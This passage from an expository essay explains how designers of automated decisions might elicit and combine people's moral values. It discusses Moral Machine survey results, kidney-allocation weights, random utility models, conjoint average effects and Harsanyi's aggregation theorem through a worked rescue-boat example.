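- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France, and territories that France once governed or still does.

The preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Respondents in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for women and for fit people, and a much weaker one for humans over pets. All three clusters had about the same slight preference for pedestrians and moderate preference for people crossing legally. These are mostly differences in strength, and even the Eastern cluster preferred to spare the young.

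Some of the national differences correlate with countries' economies, institutions and cultures. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly (a correlation of 0.41), and those in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally. Respondents in individualistic cultures more strongly preferred saving the greater number. Awad and colleagues take these patterns as a sign that the data are reliable. The patterns make it unlikely that visitors clicked at random, but they could equally appear if the visitors from every country were unusually young and male.

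Even with a perfect sample of each country, researchers would still have to decide how much each country should count. The published worldwide figures weight countries by how many people from each visited the site, which favours the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France. Equal weighting would count Luxembourg as much as India, and weighting by population would let a few large countries dominate. Awad and colleagues consider all three schemes defensible but open to criticism.

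### Which features to show

A survey can only find weights for features it includes. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) complain that the Moral Machine's designers gave no clear basis for their nine factors and no way for participants to add others. They also point out that a click doesn't show why a respondent chose an outcome. A respondent may spare a child because children are less able to get out of the way, or because everyone deserves the chance to live a certain number of years.

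The two reasons should enter the boat calculation in different places. If respondents favour the child because a child is more likely to drown without help, the dispatcher has already counted that in the 0.8, which is how much the boat improves the child's chance of survival. Raising w as well would count it twice. If they favour the child because a child has had fewer years of life, the dispatcher should count that in w.

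Gros and her colleagues, some of whom work at TNO, the Netherlands' national organisation for applied research, developed a method that lets participants contribute to the list of features:

1. The researchers draw up a first list from medical ethics and the psychology of harm. It includes physical and psychological harm, vulnerability, moral responsibility for the danger, legality, social status, damage to the car and arrival time. It also includes "fair innings", the idea that everyone should have an equal chance to live a certain number of years, and the use of a lottery.
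2. They write pairs of traffic scenarios, one in which serious harm is likely and one from ordinary driving. In one scenario an empty car with failed brakes approaches a crossing where a cashier and a lawyer are walking.
3. Participants rate how relevant every item on the list is to each scenario, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), and explain their ratings.
4. After each scenario, and again at the end, participants can propose features that the list lacks. The researchers then revise the list.

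The participants were 100 people under 35, recruited on campus and paid €10 each. In the dangerous scenarios, physical harm had the highest average rating, 4.61, followed by psychological harm at 3.69 and vulnerability at 3.55. Fair innings scored 3.08. Social status came last at 1.86, although the Moral Machine had found quite a strong preference for executives over homeless people.

Some ratings depended heavily on how dangerous the situation was. Damage to the car scored 2.01 when lives were at risk and 3.80 in ordinary driving, and the legality of the car's action rose from 2.42 to 3.07 between the same two situations. Gros and colleagues conclude that the weights may have to change with the situation. But participants may instead have rated damage to the car as less relevant because much more was at stake. A dented bumper can count for the same amount in a utilitarian sum in both situations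 and still not change the decision when someone is about to die.

Only about half of the participants thought that the original list was complete. The others most often wanted it to include the car's surroundings, such as whether the car was in a city or on an empty country road, and how a crash would affect them. The researchers turned this into a new attribute, environmental harm, which covers damage to nature, animals and property. They also added energy efficiency. Although the suggestions came from participants, the researchers still decided how to name and classify them.

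The ratings can't serve as value weights because participants never had to give up one thing to get another. Physical harm was rated 4.61, about 2.3 times the 2.01 for damage to the car, but that doesn't mean a death is 2.3 times as bad as a wrecked car. The method is useful for listing values, but a designer would still need to ask people about trade-offs to weight them.

### Certain outcomes or risky ones

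In a Moral Machine dilemma, each person is certain to die or certain to survive, and the visitor knows for sure who is a child and who is a doctor. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. The dispatcher has to choose between a 0.6 improvement in two people's chances of survival and a 0.8 improvement in one person's. To apply Moral Machine answers to this choice, its designers must assume that respondents value a 0.8 chance of rescue 0.8 times as much as a certain rescue, which respondents may not accept.

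Health economists include risk in the question by using the standard gamble, the method that gave w = 1/p in the boat case. The respondent imagines living with some illness and chooses between staying ill for certain and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills her. If full health scores 1 and death scores 0, the p at which she finds the two options equally good is the utility of living with the illness. A respondent who would accept at most a 10 per cent risk of death to be cured gives living with the illness a utility of 0.9.

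In the boat case, however, the respondent is gambling with other people's lives instead of her own. That may change her answer, because people who take risks for themselves can be unwilling to take them for a stranger.

A person trade-off asks for a number and involves no risk. The interviewer might ask how many elderly people would have to survive for the result to be as good as saving ten children. If the respondent says 16, and w is the value of saving one child relative to saving one elderly person, then 10w = 16 and w is 1.6. This is close to what a utilitarian designer wants to know, because the answer gives an exchange rate rather than only a limit on it.

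The two methods can give different weights for the same person. Suppose that the respondent who said 16 dislikes leaving a rescue to chance. She would give up the certain rescue of one elderly person for a gamble on the child only if p were at least 0.8, so her w is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The dispatcher would send the boat to the elderly pair if it used 1.25 and to the child if it used 1.6. For her, 1.6 is probably the better weight, because her dislike of chance made the certain rescue more attractive and neither of the dispatcher's options is certain.

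Person trade-offs rest on their own assumption, that saving ten people is ten times as good as saving one. They also let the interviewer check consistency. If a respondent thinks one child is equal to two adults, and one adult is equal to three elderly people, then she should think one child is equal to six elderly people. If she says four, at least one of her answers is wrong, and the interviewer can ask her about it. Some respondents will refuse to name any number, either because they would save the child however many others would die or because they object to trading lives at all. These refusals are awkward for a designer who needs a finite w, but it is better to know about them.

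Both methods take a lot of effort. An interviewer who halves the range of p with each question needs five questions to narrow it to 1/32 of the full range, and that measures only one trade-off for one person. By contrast, a Moral Machine visitor could answer thirteen dilemmas with little more than thirteen clicks.

The designers could also describe the boat's actual situation, including the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, and ask respondents where the boat should go. This avoids assuming that respondents maximise expected utility. But the answer applies only to that pair of probabilities. For an accident with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the designers would have to ask again or go back to a formula.

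### Which answers to allow

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to pick one of two outcomes. They couldn't answer that both were equally good, that they were undecided, or that the car should choose at random. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this forced-choice format produced the apparent preference for treating lives unequally. In their studies, participants could also choose equal treatment, and most did.

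Their result is more compatible with the Moral Machine's than it appears. Suppose that a share e of the answers to a dilemma comes from people who want equal treatment and who, when forced to choose, pick each side half of the time. Their answers add nothing to the effect, so the effect can't be larger than 1 − e. An effect of 0.12 for gender is therefore compatible with up to 88 per cent of the answers coming from people who think that gender should make no difference. For age, with an effect of 0.49, the limit is 51 per cent. That share could be higher still if people who want equal treatment lean slightly towards the child when forced to choose, because a forced choice doesn't record how strong a preference is.

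The Moral Machine researchers replied that Bigman and Gray had used loaded language. They argued that "treating people equally" sounds good, and that participants might find the option less attractive if its description made clear what it would involve. They noted that Bigman and Gray's second study described the option less positively than the first, and that in half of the questions the share of people who chose equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. This is a fair criticism of the exact percentages, but it doesn't justify the forced choice, because a format with no equality option can't measure support for equality.

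It is also unclear what a machine should do when people vote for equality. Paulo and Bigman later argued that "equal" treatment can mean different things, and they prefer to speak of impartiality. In the boat case, equal treatment could mean giving each life the same value, so that w = 1 and the boat goes to the elderly pair. It could also mean tossing a coin between the two sites, or holding a lottery in which each of the three people has one ticket, so that site A wins two times out of three. A respondent who clicks on "treat them equally" has not chosen between these, so a designer who programs any one of them is guessing what the respondent meant.

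Participants in Gros and colleagues' study could rate a lottery explicitly, and they rated it low, at 2.39 out of 5 in the dangerous scenarios and 2.03 in ordinary driving. Perhaps people who want equal treatment mostly want the machine to ignore personal features, and don't want it to choose at random. Gros and colleagues suspect that social status mattered more in the Moral Machine than in their own study partly because visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose the outcome they considered least bad. They add that the difference might also arise because their own participants were European students.

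Wanting equality is only one reason for not choosing. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh et al., 2021) uses a survey about hypothetical kidney transplants to study people who don't want to pick either patient. Someone may be undecided because the patients seem about equally deserving, because both outcomes are terrible, or because each patient is ahead on a different feature. The paper turns explanations like these into mathematical models, which can describe people's answers whether or not the survey lets them say they are undecided.

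The reason for being undecided matters when a designer wants to use the answers. A respondent who is undecided about the boat because the options seem equally good to her has a w close to 1.5, which is useful to know. One who is undecided because she refuses to rank lives by age would reject that number. A survey with a single "undecided" button would record the same answer in both cases, so a follow-up question asking why would help.

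### How often to ask

Most surveys ask each person a question once and treat the answer as what that person thinks. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. Participants read about two patients who needed a kidney and decided who should get the only one available. In the first of two studies, the patients differed in how much life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they drank and whether they had committed serious crimes. The second study used years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity.

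Each session contained 60 comparisons, including six that appeared in every session (and twice per session in the second study). The researchers chose three easy comparisons and three controversial ones for this set. To make the repeats harder to recognise, they swapped the patients between left and right and changed the order of the features. They recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but many dropped out, and the results come from the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers.

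Stability is the share of a participant's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. It was at least 99 per cent in the easy cases. In the controversial ones, participants changed their answers about 10–18 per cent of the time on average. One controversial case compared a patient who would gain 20 years of life with one who would gain only 10 but had waited longer and had an elderly dependent, and stability in that case was 86.4 per cent. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study answered all six repeated comparisons the same way every time.

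By this definition stability can't fall below 50 per cent, and someone who tossed a fair coin 20 times would average about 59 per cent, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. A score of 86 per cent is therefore well above random, but it shows less stability than the same score would on a scale that started at zero.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the instability. In the second study participants had to confirm every choice, and they went back and changed their answer less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. In the case just described, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and used the weights to score the patients. In the controversial cases, participants' answers were less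 stable when their own weights gave the two patients similar scores (a correlation of 0.43). Since the researchers estimated the weights from the same people's answers, including the unstable ones, the method could account for some of this correlation, but the correlation is consistent with the longer response times.

This makes w hard to estimate. Easy questions get stable answers but reveal little about w, since nearly everyone would save ten children over one elderly person, whether their w is 1.2 or 7. To find out whether a respondent's w is above or below 1.5, the survey has to ask about cases she finds close, and she may answer those differently next week.

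Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each participant's answers from each session, and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person made the same prediction about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent for models of different people. The real gap between people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with others is probably larger than six points, for two reasons. First, when the researchers created artificial participants who followed fixed rules, the models from different sessions still matched only 88 per cent of the time, because 60 answers are too few to recover the rules exactly. Second, they compared different people using models trained on all of each person's sessions, which are less noisy than the single-session models.

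The study measures how stable individuals' answers are, not how stable the pooled result of a survey would be. The pooled result can stay much the same even when many people change their answers. Suppose that 60 out of 100 residents usually favour site A and 40 usually favour site B, and that each of them gives the less usual answer 14 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The expected vote for A is 60 × 0.86 + 40 × 0.14 = 57.2, which is a smaller majority but still a majority. A would be more likely to lose its majority if many people changed their answers for the same reason, for instance because a child had drowned nearby the week before.

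Pooling helps less when opinion is almost evenly divided. In the case with 86.4 per cent stability, participants chose the patient with the longer wait 52.9 per cent of the time. Boerstler and colleagues think the instability makes it hard to be sure of that majority. The small sample is probably a bigger problem, because with only 52 participants, chance differences in who took part could shift the result by several points.

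Boerstler and colleagues' participants had nothing at stake, lived mostly in the United States, and answered questions about one kind of decision. Doctors or kidney patients might be more or less consistent in their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had earlier found changes of a similar size in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, where 8 to 20 per cent of participants switched sides, so the finding is not limited to decisions about kidneys. For decisions this serious, Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating the questions on different days. Their results suggest that a designer could save effort by repeating only the questions where the choice is close.

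### Reasons behind the choices

Repeating a question shows whether an answer is stable but not how the respondent reached it. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty people about who should receive a kidney and asked them to explain their judgements. The participants differed in how much weight they gave the patients' features and in how they decided. Many used rules of thumb to simplify the comparison, some changed their opinions, and some lacked confidence in their answers because they wanted to know more about the patients.

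Twenty interviews can't show how common any of this is, but they do show that some people don't decide by adding up weighted features, as respondents are usually assumed to do. A rule of thumb may not correspond to any set of weights. Suppose a resident always saves the greater number and considers age only to break ties. She would save one child over one elderly person, so her w must be above 1. But she would also save eleven elderly people over ten children, which requires a w below 1.1, and 101 elderly people over 100 children, which requires a w below 1.01. This limit gets closer to 1 as the groups grow, so no single w fits all of her answers, even though she applies a clear rule consistently. Designers could program her rule, but to learn it they would have to ask her how she decides as well as what she would choose.

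## Turning choices into numerical values

Surveys record people's choices, but calculating expected utility requires numerical utilities. Researchers usually estimate these utilities with a random utility model, a statistical model that assumes people choose the outcome with the higher utility, subject to random error. They look for the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable under this model.

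### The random utility model

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, apply a standard version to the Moral Machine's data. Each type of character, such as a girl or a dog, has a utility uᵢ, and lᵢ is the number of characters of that type on one side of the road. The value of saving a side is the sum of its members' utilities:

v = Σ uᵢ × lᵢ

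The chance that a respondent saves the left side follows the softmax rule, which for two options is the same as the logistic rule:

P(left) = exp(v_left) / (exp(v_left) + exp(v_right))

The chance that each side is chosen depends only on the gap between the two values. If there is no gap, each side has a 50 per cent chance. A gap of 1 raises the higher-valued side's chance to 73 per cent, a gap of 2 to 88 per cent and a gap of 3 to 95 per cent. Researchers can also calculate the gap from the probability P that the higher-valued side is chosen, because the gap equals the log-odds of that choice, ln(P / (1 − P)).

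The rule follows from assuming that a respondent's utility for each side is v plus a random error with a particular distribution, and that she picks the side with the higher utility. McFadden proved in 1973 that errors with a certain lopsided distribution produce exactly the softmax rule, as the same team explain in an earlier paper, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019). In the Thurstone–Mosteller version, the errors follow the normal bell curve instead, so P(left) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below v_left − v_right.

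"Error" can include both carelessness and wavering, and many of Boerstler and colleagues' participants did waver in close cases. When researchers fit one set of utilities to everybody, error also includes disagreement between people. A 70/30 split could come from a hundred people who each save the child 70 per cent of the time, or from seventy who always save the child and thirty who never do. The formula gives the same utilities in both cases.

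### Estimating w for the rescue boat

Suppose the rescue service asks residents about two rescues that are certain to succeed, and that 70 per cent would save one child over one elderly person, while 75 per cent would save two elderly people over one child. Write u_C for the utility of saving the child and u_E for that of saving one elderly person. The logistic rule gives two equations:

u_C − u_E = ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.847

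2u_E − u_C = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.099

Adding them gives u_E = 1.946, so u_C = 2.793 and w = 2.793 / 1.946 = 1.44, just below the break-even value of 1.5. Site B scores 0.8 × 1.44 = 1.15 against site A's 1.2, so the boat goes to the elderly pair. The choice of error distribution hardly matters here, since the Thurstone–Mosteller version gives utilities of 1.20 and 1.72, and w is again 1.44.

Both questions are necessary. The first determines the difference between the utilities but not their ratio. Utilities of 1 and 1.847 predict a 70/30 split, and so do utilities of 10 and 10.847, but w would be 1.85 in the first case and 1.08 in the second. The second question determines the ratio because it compares different numbers of people.

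It is tempting to skip the second question and read w straight off the first. The odds of saving the child are 70 to 30, or 2.33, so perhaps a child is worth 2.33 elderly people. This reading seems natural if the researcher writes the same model in its Bradley–Terry form, in which each outcome has a positive score p and

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A child whose score is 2.33 times an elderly person's wins 70 per cent of the time. If the dispatcher uses 2.33 as w, site B scores 1.87 and the boat goes to the child, whereas it went to the other site under the earlier conversion of the same 70 per cent.

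The Bradley–Terry score is the exponential of the utility, p = exp(u), which is why the ratio of 2.33 misleads. If saving nobody has a utility of 0, it has a score of 1. Saving one elderly person then scores 7, saving the child scores 16.33, and saving two elderly people scores 49. The last two scores are in the ratio 3 to 1, which matches the 75 per cent preference for saving the two elderly people. But the scores make two elderly people worth seven times as much as one, because adding utilities multiplies scores. Adding up scores is therefore inconsistent with the model that produced them. A simpler objection to 2.33 is that it puts one child above two elderly people, although three quarters of the respondents chose the two elderly people.

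So 1.44 is the better estimate, though I would not call it a safe one. These utilities imply that one respondent in eight would choose to save nobody rather than one elderly person, when hardly anyone would. The model goes wrong because it assumes that errors are equally large in every comparison, but people make fewer errors when one outcome is plainly better. Suppose two patients are identical except that one will live a week longer, and 95 per cent of respondents would rather save that one. The log-odds are 2.94, so on the same scale the extra week would be worth more than the child's whole life.

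Log-odds measure how reliably people choose one outcome over another, but people can choose reliably even when little is at stake, if the choice is easy. Designers can reduce this problem with a form of the person trade-off, in which they vary the sizes of the groups until respondents split evenly. An even split implies a utility gap of zero, however widely the errors are spread, so an even split between ten children and fourteen elderly people gives a w of 1.4 in either version of the random utility model.

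### The dispute over kidney weights

Researchers have disagreed about turning people's choices into numerical values. In a kidney exchange, an algorithm matches patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor so that they can swap donors. Committees usually set the weights that the algorithm gives to patients. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tested a way to get these weights from the public in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*.

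Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people to name attributes that a policy for allocating kidneys morally ought to take into account, and others that it ought not to. Age came up most often, probably in part because the question had mentioned it as an example, followed by health-related behaviour and general health. They gave each of these three attributes two levels, which makes eight types of patient, and showed all 28 possible pairs to each of 289 new respondents, who chose which patient should get the only kidney. They then fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the 8,092 answers. The table also gives the natural logarithm of each score, which is the corresponding utility in a random utility model.

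| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1 | 0 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 | −1.44 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 | −2.27 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 | −2.66 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 | −3.33 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 | −3.73 |
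| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 | −4.48 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 | −5.89 |

The top score is about 361 times the bottom one. An algorithm that maximised the total score would select one transplant for a patient of the highest-scoring type over 361 transplants for patients of the lowest-scoring type. Freedman and colleagues prevented this by having their algorithm first find the largest possible number of transplants, ignoring patients' types, and use the scores only to break ties between solutions that reach that number. They thought any wider use of the scores was inappropriate because respondents had never compared different numbers of patients.

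In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, parallel work on self-driving cars, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) objected to any use of the scores as measures of benefit, and called this arguably the main limitation of the kidney study. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, the scores are in the ratio 9 to 1, but saving the young patient isn't necessarily worth nine times as much to society.

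Freedman and colleagues accept the point about their own scores. The first score is more than four times the second, but they say this does not make the first patient more than four times as important to save. They defend the scores on practical grounds. When they replaced them with weights in the same order but almost equal in size, from 1 down to 0.993, and ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, the proportion of each type of patient matched was very similar. The order did matter. An algorithm that ignored the types matched about 62 per cent of patients of every type, whereas the one with the scores matched the first type nearly twice as often as the last. Almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types make them hard to match.

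Noothigattu and colleagues are right about what the scores mean, and the simulations show that the mistake does little harm when the scores only break ties. Even then, the mistake can change a decision. Suppose one solution saves a patient of the first type and one of the last, and another saves two patients of the second type. The first solution wins on the original scores, by 1.003 to 0.473, but loses on the nearly equal weights, by 1.993 to 1.998. Such cases evidently had little effect on the simulation totals.

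The boat case differs because its two options involve different numbers of people. The tie-breaking rule uses the scores only when the expected numbers saved are equal, and here they are 1.2 and 0.8. Taking logarithms of the kidney scores would not produce value weights either. Each question compared one patient with one other, so the answers determine the differences between utilities but not the zero point, and the same is true of the first rescue question on its own.

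### Estimating one person's values from a few answers

A single set of utilities for everybody hides disagreements that a designer may want to know about. Estimating a separate set for each person is difficult because there is little data on each one. Noothigattu and colleagues had an average of about 14 Moral Machine answers per person to cover twenty types of character, and they concede that this may be too few for truly accurate individual models.

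Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, deal with the shortage in two ways. First, they describe the characters and their situation by 18 abstract features, such as being female, old or a doctor, and estimate weights for the features instead of the characters. An answer about a female doctor then gives some information about all women and all doctors. Second, they use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats each person's weights as a random draw from a bell curve centred on their group's average weights. The model estimates the individuals and the group together, using each person's answers to estimate the group average and the group average to supplement each person's answers. It also estimates how the weights are correlated. If people in a group who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, an answer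 about an infant shifts the estimate for pregnancy too.

A simplified calculation for the boat shows the effect on one resident. Suppose that w averages 1.44 among residents with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that one resident's few answers give an estimate of 1.7 with a standard error of 0.6. The variance of her estimate is four times the variance within the group, so it gets a quarter of the weight given to the group average, and the combined estimate of her w is 0.8 × 1.44 + 0.2 × 1.7 = 1.49. The boat would go to the child based on her answers alone, but to the elderly pair based on the combined estimate. If she answered enough further questions, consistently with her earlier answers, to halve her standard error, the combined estimate would rise to 1.57.

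To test the model, Kim and colleagues took 10,000 respondents who had completed a session and drew samples of between 4 and 128 people. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler models:

- one shared set of weights for the characters;
- one shared set of weights for the abstract features;
- separate feature weights for each person, with no group to connect them.

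The hierarchical model predicted best, and its accuracy rose as the samples grew. The third model could not improve in this way because it does not use other people's answers to estimate a person's values. The comparison supports pooling as a way to predict answers on average. It is less reassuring for someone with unusual values, because pooling moves the estimate of her values towards those of her group until she has answered enough questions to offset this. The result also depends on who counts as her group, and Kim and colleagues treated each sample as a single group in this test.

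Kim and colleagues found some support for the estimated utilities in response times, which the model had not used. Among 1,727 American respondents, answers took longer when the model put the probability of swerving near one half. This fits the idea that people find it hard to choose between options of similar value. They suggest also using response times to estimate the utilities, since a quick answer may indicate a large difference in value between the options.

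### How well summed utilities predict choices

A value weight means little if people do not choose by adding up utilities. Agrawal and colleagues tested whether people choose this way, using 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. They fitted several models to about 80 per cent of the data and used them to predict the rest.

| Model | What it uses | Correct predictions |
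|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Penalties for a side if saving it requires a swerve or if its members are crossing illegally | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian | One utility for each of the twenty types of character | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | The twenty utilities and the two penalties | 75.6% |
| Neural network | Any pattern in the same information | 76.8% |
| Upper bound | The majority's answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

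The upper bound is below 100 per cent because respondents who face the same dilemma disagree, and none of these models knows who is answering. A coin toss would get 50 per cent, so summed utilities go about 72 per cent of the way from guessing to the upper bound. The hybrid goes about 84 per cent of the way with 22 numbers, and the neural network 88 per cent with more than three thousand. (The true ceiling may be a little lower, since Agrawal and colleagues calculated the upper bound on the same answers it had to predict.)

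The team's earlier paper, on about 12.5 million of these decisions, also tested a model that gives every character, including the animals, the same utility. That model got only 57.1 per cent right, against 73.2 per cent for one with separate utilities. Many dilemmas put equal numbers on the two sides, and a model that only counts characters has to guess in all of them, so its low score is not good evidence that respondents ignored numbers.

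Agrawal and colleagues looked for what the hybrid was missing by comparing its predictions with the neural network's instead of with the raw answers. Raw answers can mislead even when hundreds of people have given them. In one dilemma the car could hit four people or a dog and three cats, and 99.4 per cent of 649 respondents apparently chose to kill the people. In 44 closely similar dilemmas, the share was between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent. The neural network predicted 16.8 per cent for the first dilemma, which looks much more believable than the recorded figure.

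The largest real errors came from dilemmas between humans and animals. When a pregnant woman crossed illegally in front of the car and a cat crossed legally on the other side, 77.9 per cent of respondents saved the woman, but the hybrid predicted that only 41.1 per cent would. Its penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in utility between a woman and a cat. Respondents seem to have followed something like a rule that humans come before animals, regardless of which was crossing illegally.

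Age produced similar errors. When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading for a man, 11.3 per cent of participants saved him at the expense of a boy, while the model predicted 41.7 per cent. Raising the boy's utility would have improved this prediction, but the same utility has to fit every other dilemma with a boy in it. Agrawal and colleagues added a term for dilemmas that set the young against the old, and others for humans against animals and the remaining contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built in. After further rounds of additions, the model matched the neural network's 76.8 per cent. The rule for humans against animals needed an exception for criminals. In a follow-up experiment, participants choosing between a person and a dog saved the person 11 to 28 per cent less often if that person was a criminal.

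Respondents also do not always add utilities. If they did, putting the same person on both sides would not change the difference between the sides' total utilities. Agrawal and colleagues compared a choice between a girl and an old woman with the same choice after adding an adult woman to each side. The addition made little difference when the girl's side was crossing legally or there was no signal. When the girl's side was crossing illegally, respondents saved it less often once the adult was added, perhaps because they excuse a child for breaking the rule but blame the adult beside her. The follow-up experiment mostly confirmed this, with three of the four predicted differences statistically significant and no difference in seven of the eight comparisons where the researchers had predicted none.

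A dispatcher could face the same problem if an adult had taken the child out despite a storm warning. Residents might then be less willing to send the boat to site B, even though it could save another person there. No positive utility for the adult can represent this reluctance. The designer would have to include responsibility in the description of the outcome or decide that the residents' reaction should not count.

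A model's statistical accuracy does not determine whether a designer should use it. The more accurate models include a penalty for swerving and a lower status for criminals because respondents behaved as if both mattered. A utilitarian designer may well prefer the plain sum, which predicts people's choices less accurately but keeps those two judgements out of the machine.

### When an average points against the majority

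Awad and colleagues avoided most of these modelling assumptions in their main results. The nine effects they reported are average marginal component effects. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) introduced this measure for surveys in which people choose between options with several randomly varied features. Each effect is the change a feature makes to an option's chance of being chosen, averaged across the option's other features, the rival option's features, and the respondents. Calculating it does not require assuming that anyone adds up utilities.

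It is easy to read a positive effect as meaning that most people prefer the feature. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that it can point the opposite way. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, reproduces their example, in which five voters rank four candidates:

- Three voters rank the Republican man first, then the Republican woman, the Democratic man and the Democratic woman. They care mostly about party, but prefer the man within each party.
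- Two voters rank the Democratic woman first, then the Republican woman, the Democratic man and the Republican man. They care mostly about gender.

A majority therefore prefers a man to a woman of the same party, whichever party it is. If each candidate faces each of the other three, the two men receive 14 of the 30 votes they could have won, and the two women receive 16 of 30. The average effect of being a man is 14/30 − 16/30 = −1/15, so men do worse than women on average.

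The same reversal can happen with rescues. Suppose three residents always save the larger group, and save the elderly when the groups are equal in size. Two others always save children over the elderly, and save the larger group when the ages are the same. All five vote on every possible pair drawn from one child, two children, one elderly person and two elderly people. The children's outcomes get 16 votes and the elderly outcomes 14, so the average effect favours children by 1/15, even though three of the five residents would save the elderly when the groups are equal in size. The two residents who put age first have more influence on this average because age decides more of their choices.

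This matters most for the Moral Machine's smaller effects. Respondents spared the female side in 56 per cent of the gender dilemmas. The result would be the same if 30 per cent of people always spared the women and the other 70 per cent, who mostly decided on other grounds, spared them only 37 per cent of the time. Most people would then lean towards men. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average alone cannot rule it out, and two gender dilemmas per session provide little information about any one person. The preference for sparing the young is harder to explain this way. They were spared 74.5 per cent of the time, so most people could lean towards the old only if that lean were very slight and a large group always spared the young.

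Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto defend the measure in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* as a meaningful way to combine individual preferences, because it shows how much a feature changes a candidate's expected share of the vote. Imai thinks the two sides agree on what the measure is and differ only over whether it is the right one for studying elections. Researchers can instead estimate the share of people who prefer a feature, but, as he points out, this requires a model of each person's preferences, which brings back the kind of assumptions that the average effect avoids.

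When a utilitarian adds up utilities, two people who care a great deal can outweigh three who care a little. The average effect can also let two people outweigh three, but it depends only on how often a feature decides each person's choices among the outcomes in the survey. A resident who always puts age first influences it more than one who uses age to break ties, even if both would be equally distressed to see the boat go to the wrong site.

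## Combining many people's values into one decision

Even after researchers have estimated every resident's utilities, the dispatcher must combine them to choose one site for the only boat. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave what is still the best-known argument for adding people's utilities together. His theorem does not settle how much weight each resident's utilities should get, and the weights can change where the boat goes.

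### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the expected utility axioms.
- The collective ranking of those gambles satisfies the same axioms.
- If every person finds two gambles equally good, the collective ranking treats them as equally good too.

Let u₁ to uₙ be utility functions that represent the preferences of n people, and let W be one that represents the collective ranking. Harsanyi proved that there must be fixed numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that

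W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

The weights can all be positive if the collective ranking also favours any gamble that somebody prefers and nobody opposes. The theorem applies only if everyone accepts the same probabilities, so it would not cover residents who dispute the dispatcher's figures of 0.6 and 0.8.

The premises imply that W is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant. By the third premise, two gambles that give every person the same expected utility must have the same W, so W depends only on the list of individual utilities. Suppose a coin toss decides between two gambles. Each person's expected utility for the toss is halfway between her utilities for the two gambles, and W for the toss must also be halfway between its two values. Only a weighted sum plus a constant always meets this requirement. A product, for example, does not. If one outcome gives two people utilities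 of 4 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 4, both products are 0. A coin toss between these outcomes gives each person an expected utility of 2, so the product is 4 when it should be 0. The sum is 4 in all three cases.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better than either outcome because it gives both people a chance. Anyone who agrees with him has to either reject the second premise or count fairness as part of the outcome, as with a coin toss between the two sites. If fairness is part of the outcome, the dispatcher also needs a number for it.

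Harsanyi's premises cannot determine the weights because each person's unit of utility is arbitrary. Multiplying the first person's utility u₁ by 10 and dividing their weight a₁ by 10 leaves the weighted sum W unchanged. Giving everyone equal weight therefore has no definite meaning without a way to compare utility between people.

### One community on three scales

Suppose w is 1.15 for 60 per cent of the residents and 2.5 for the other 40 per cent. The majority would send the boat to A, because for them B scores 0.8 × 1.15 = 0.92 and A scores 1.2. The minority would send it to B, which scores 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 for them.

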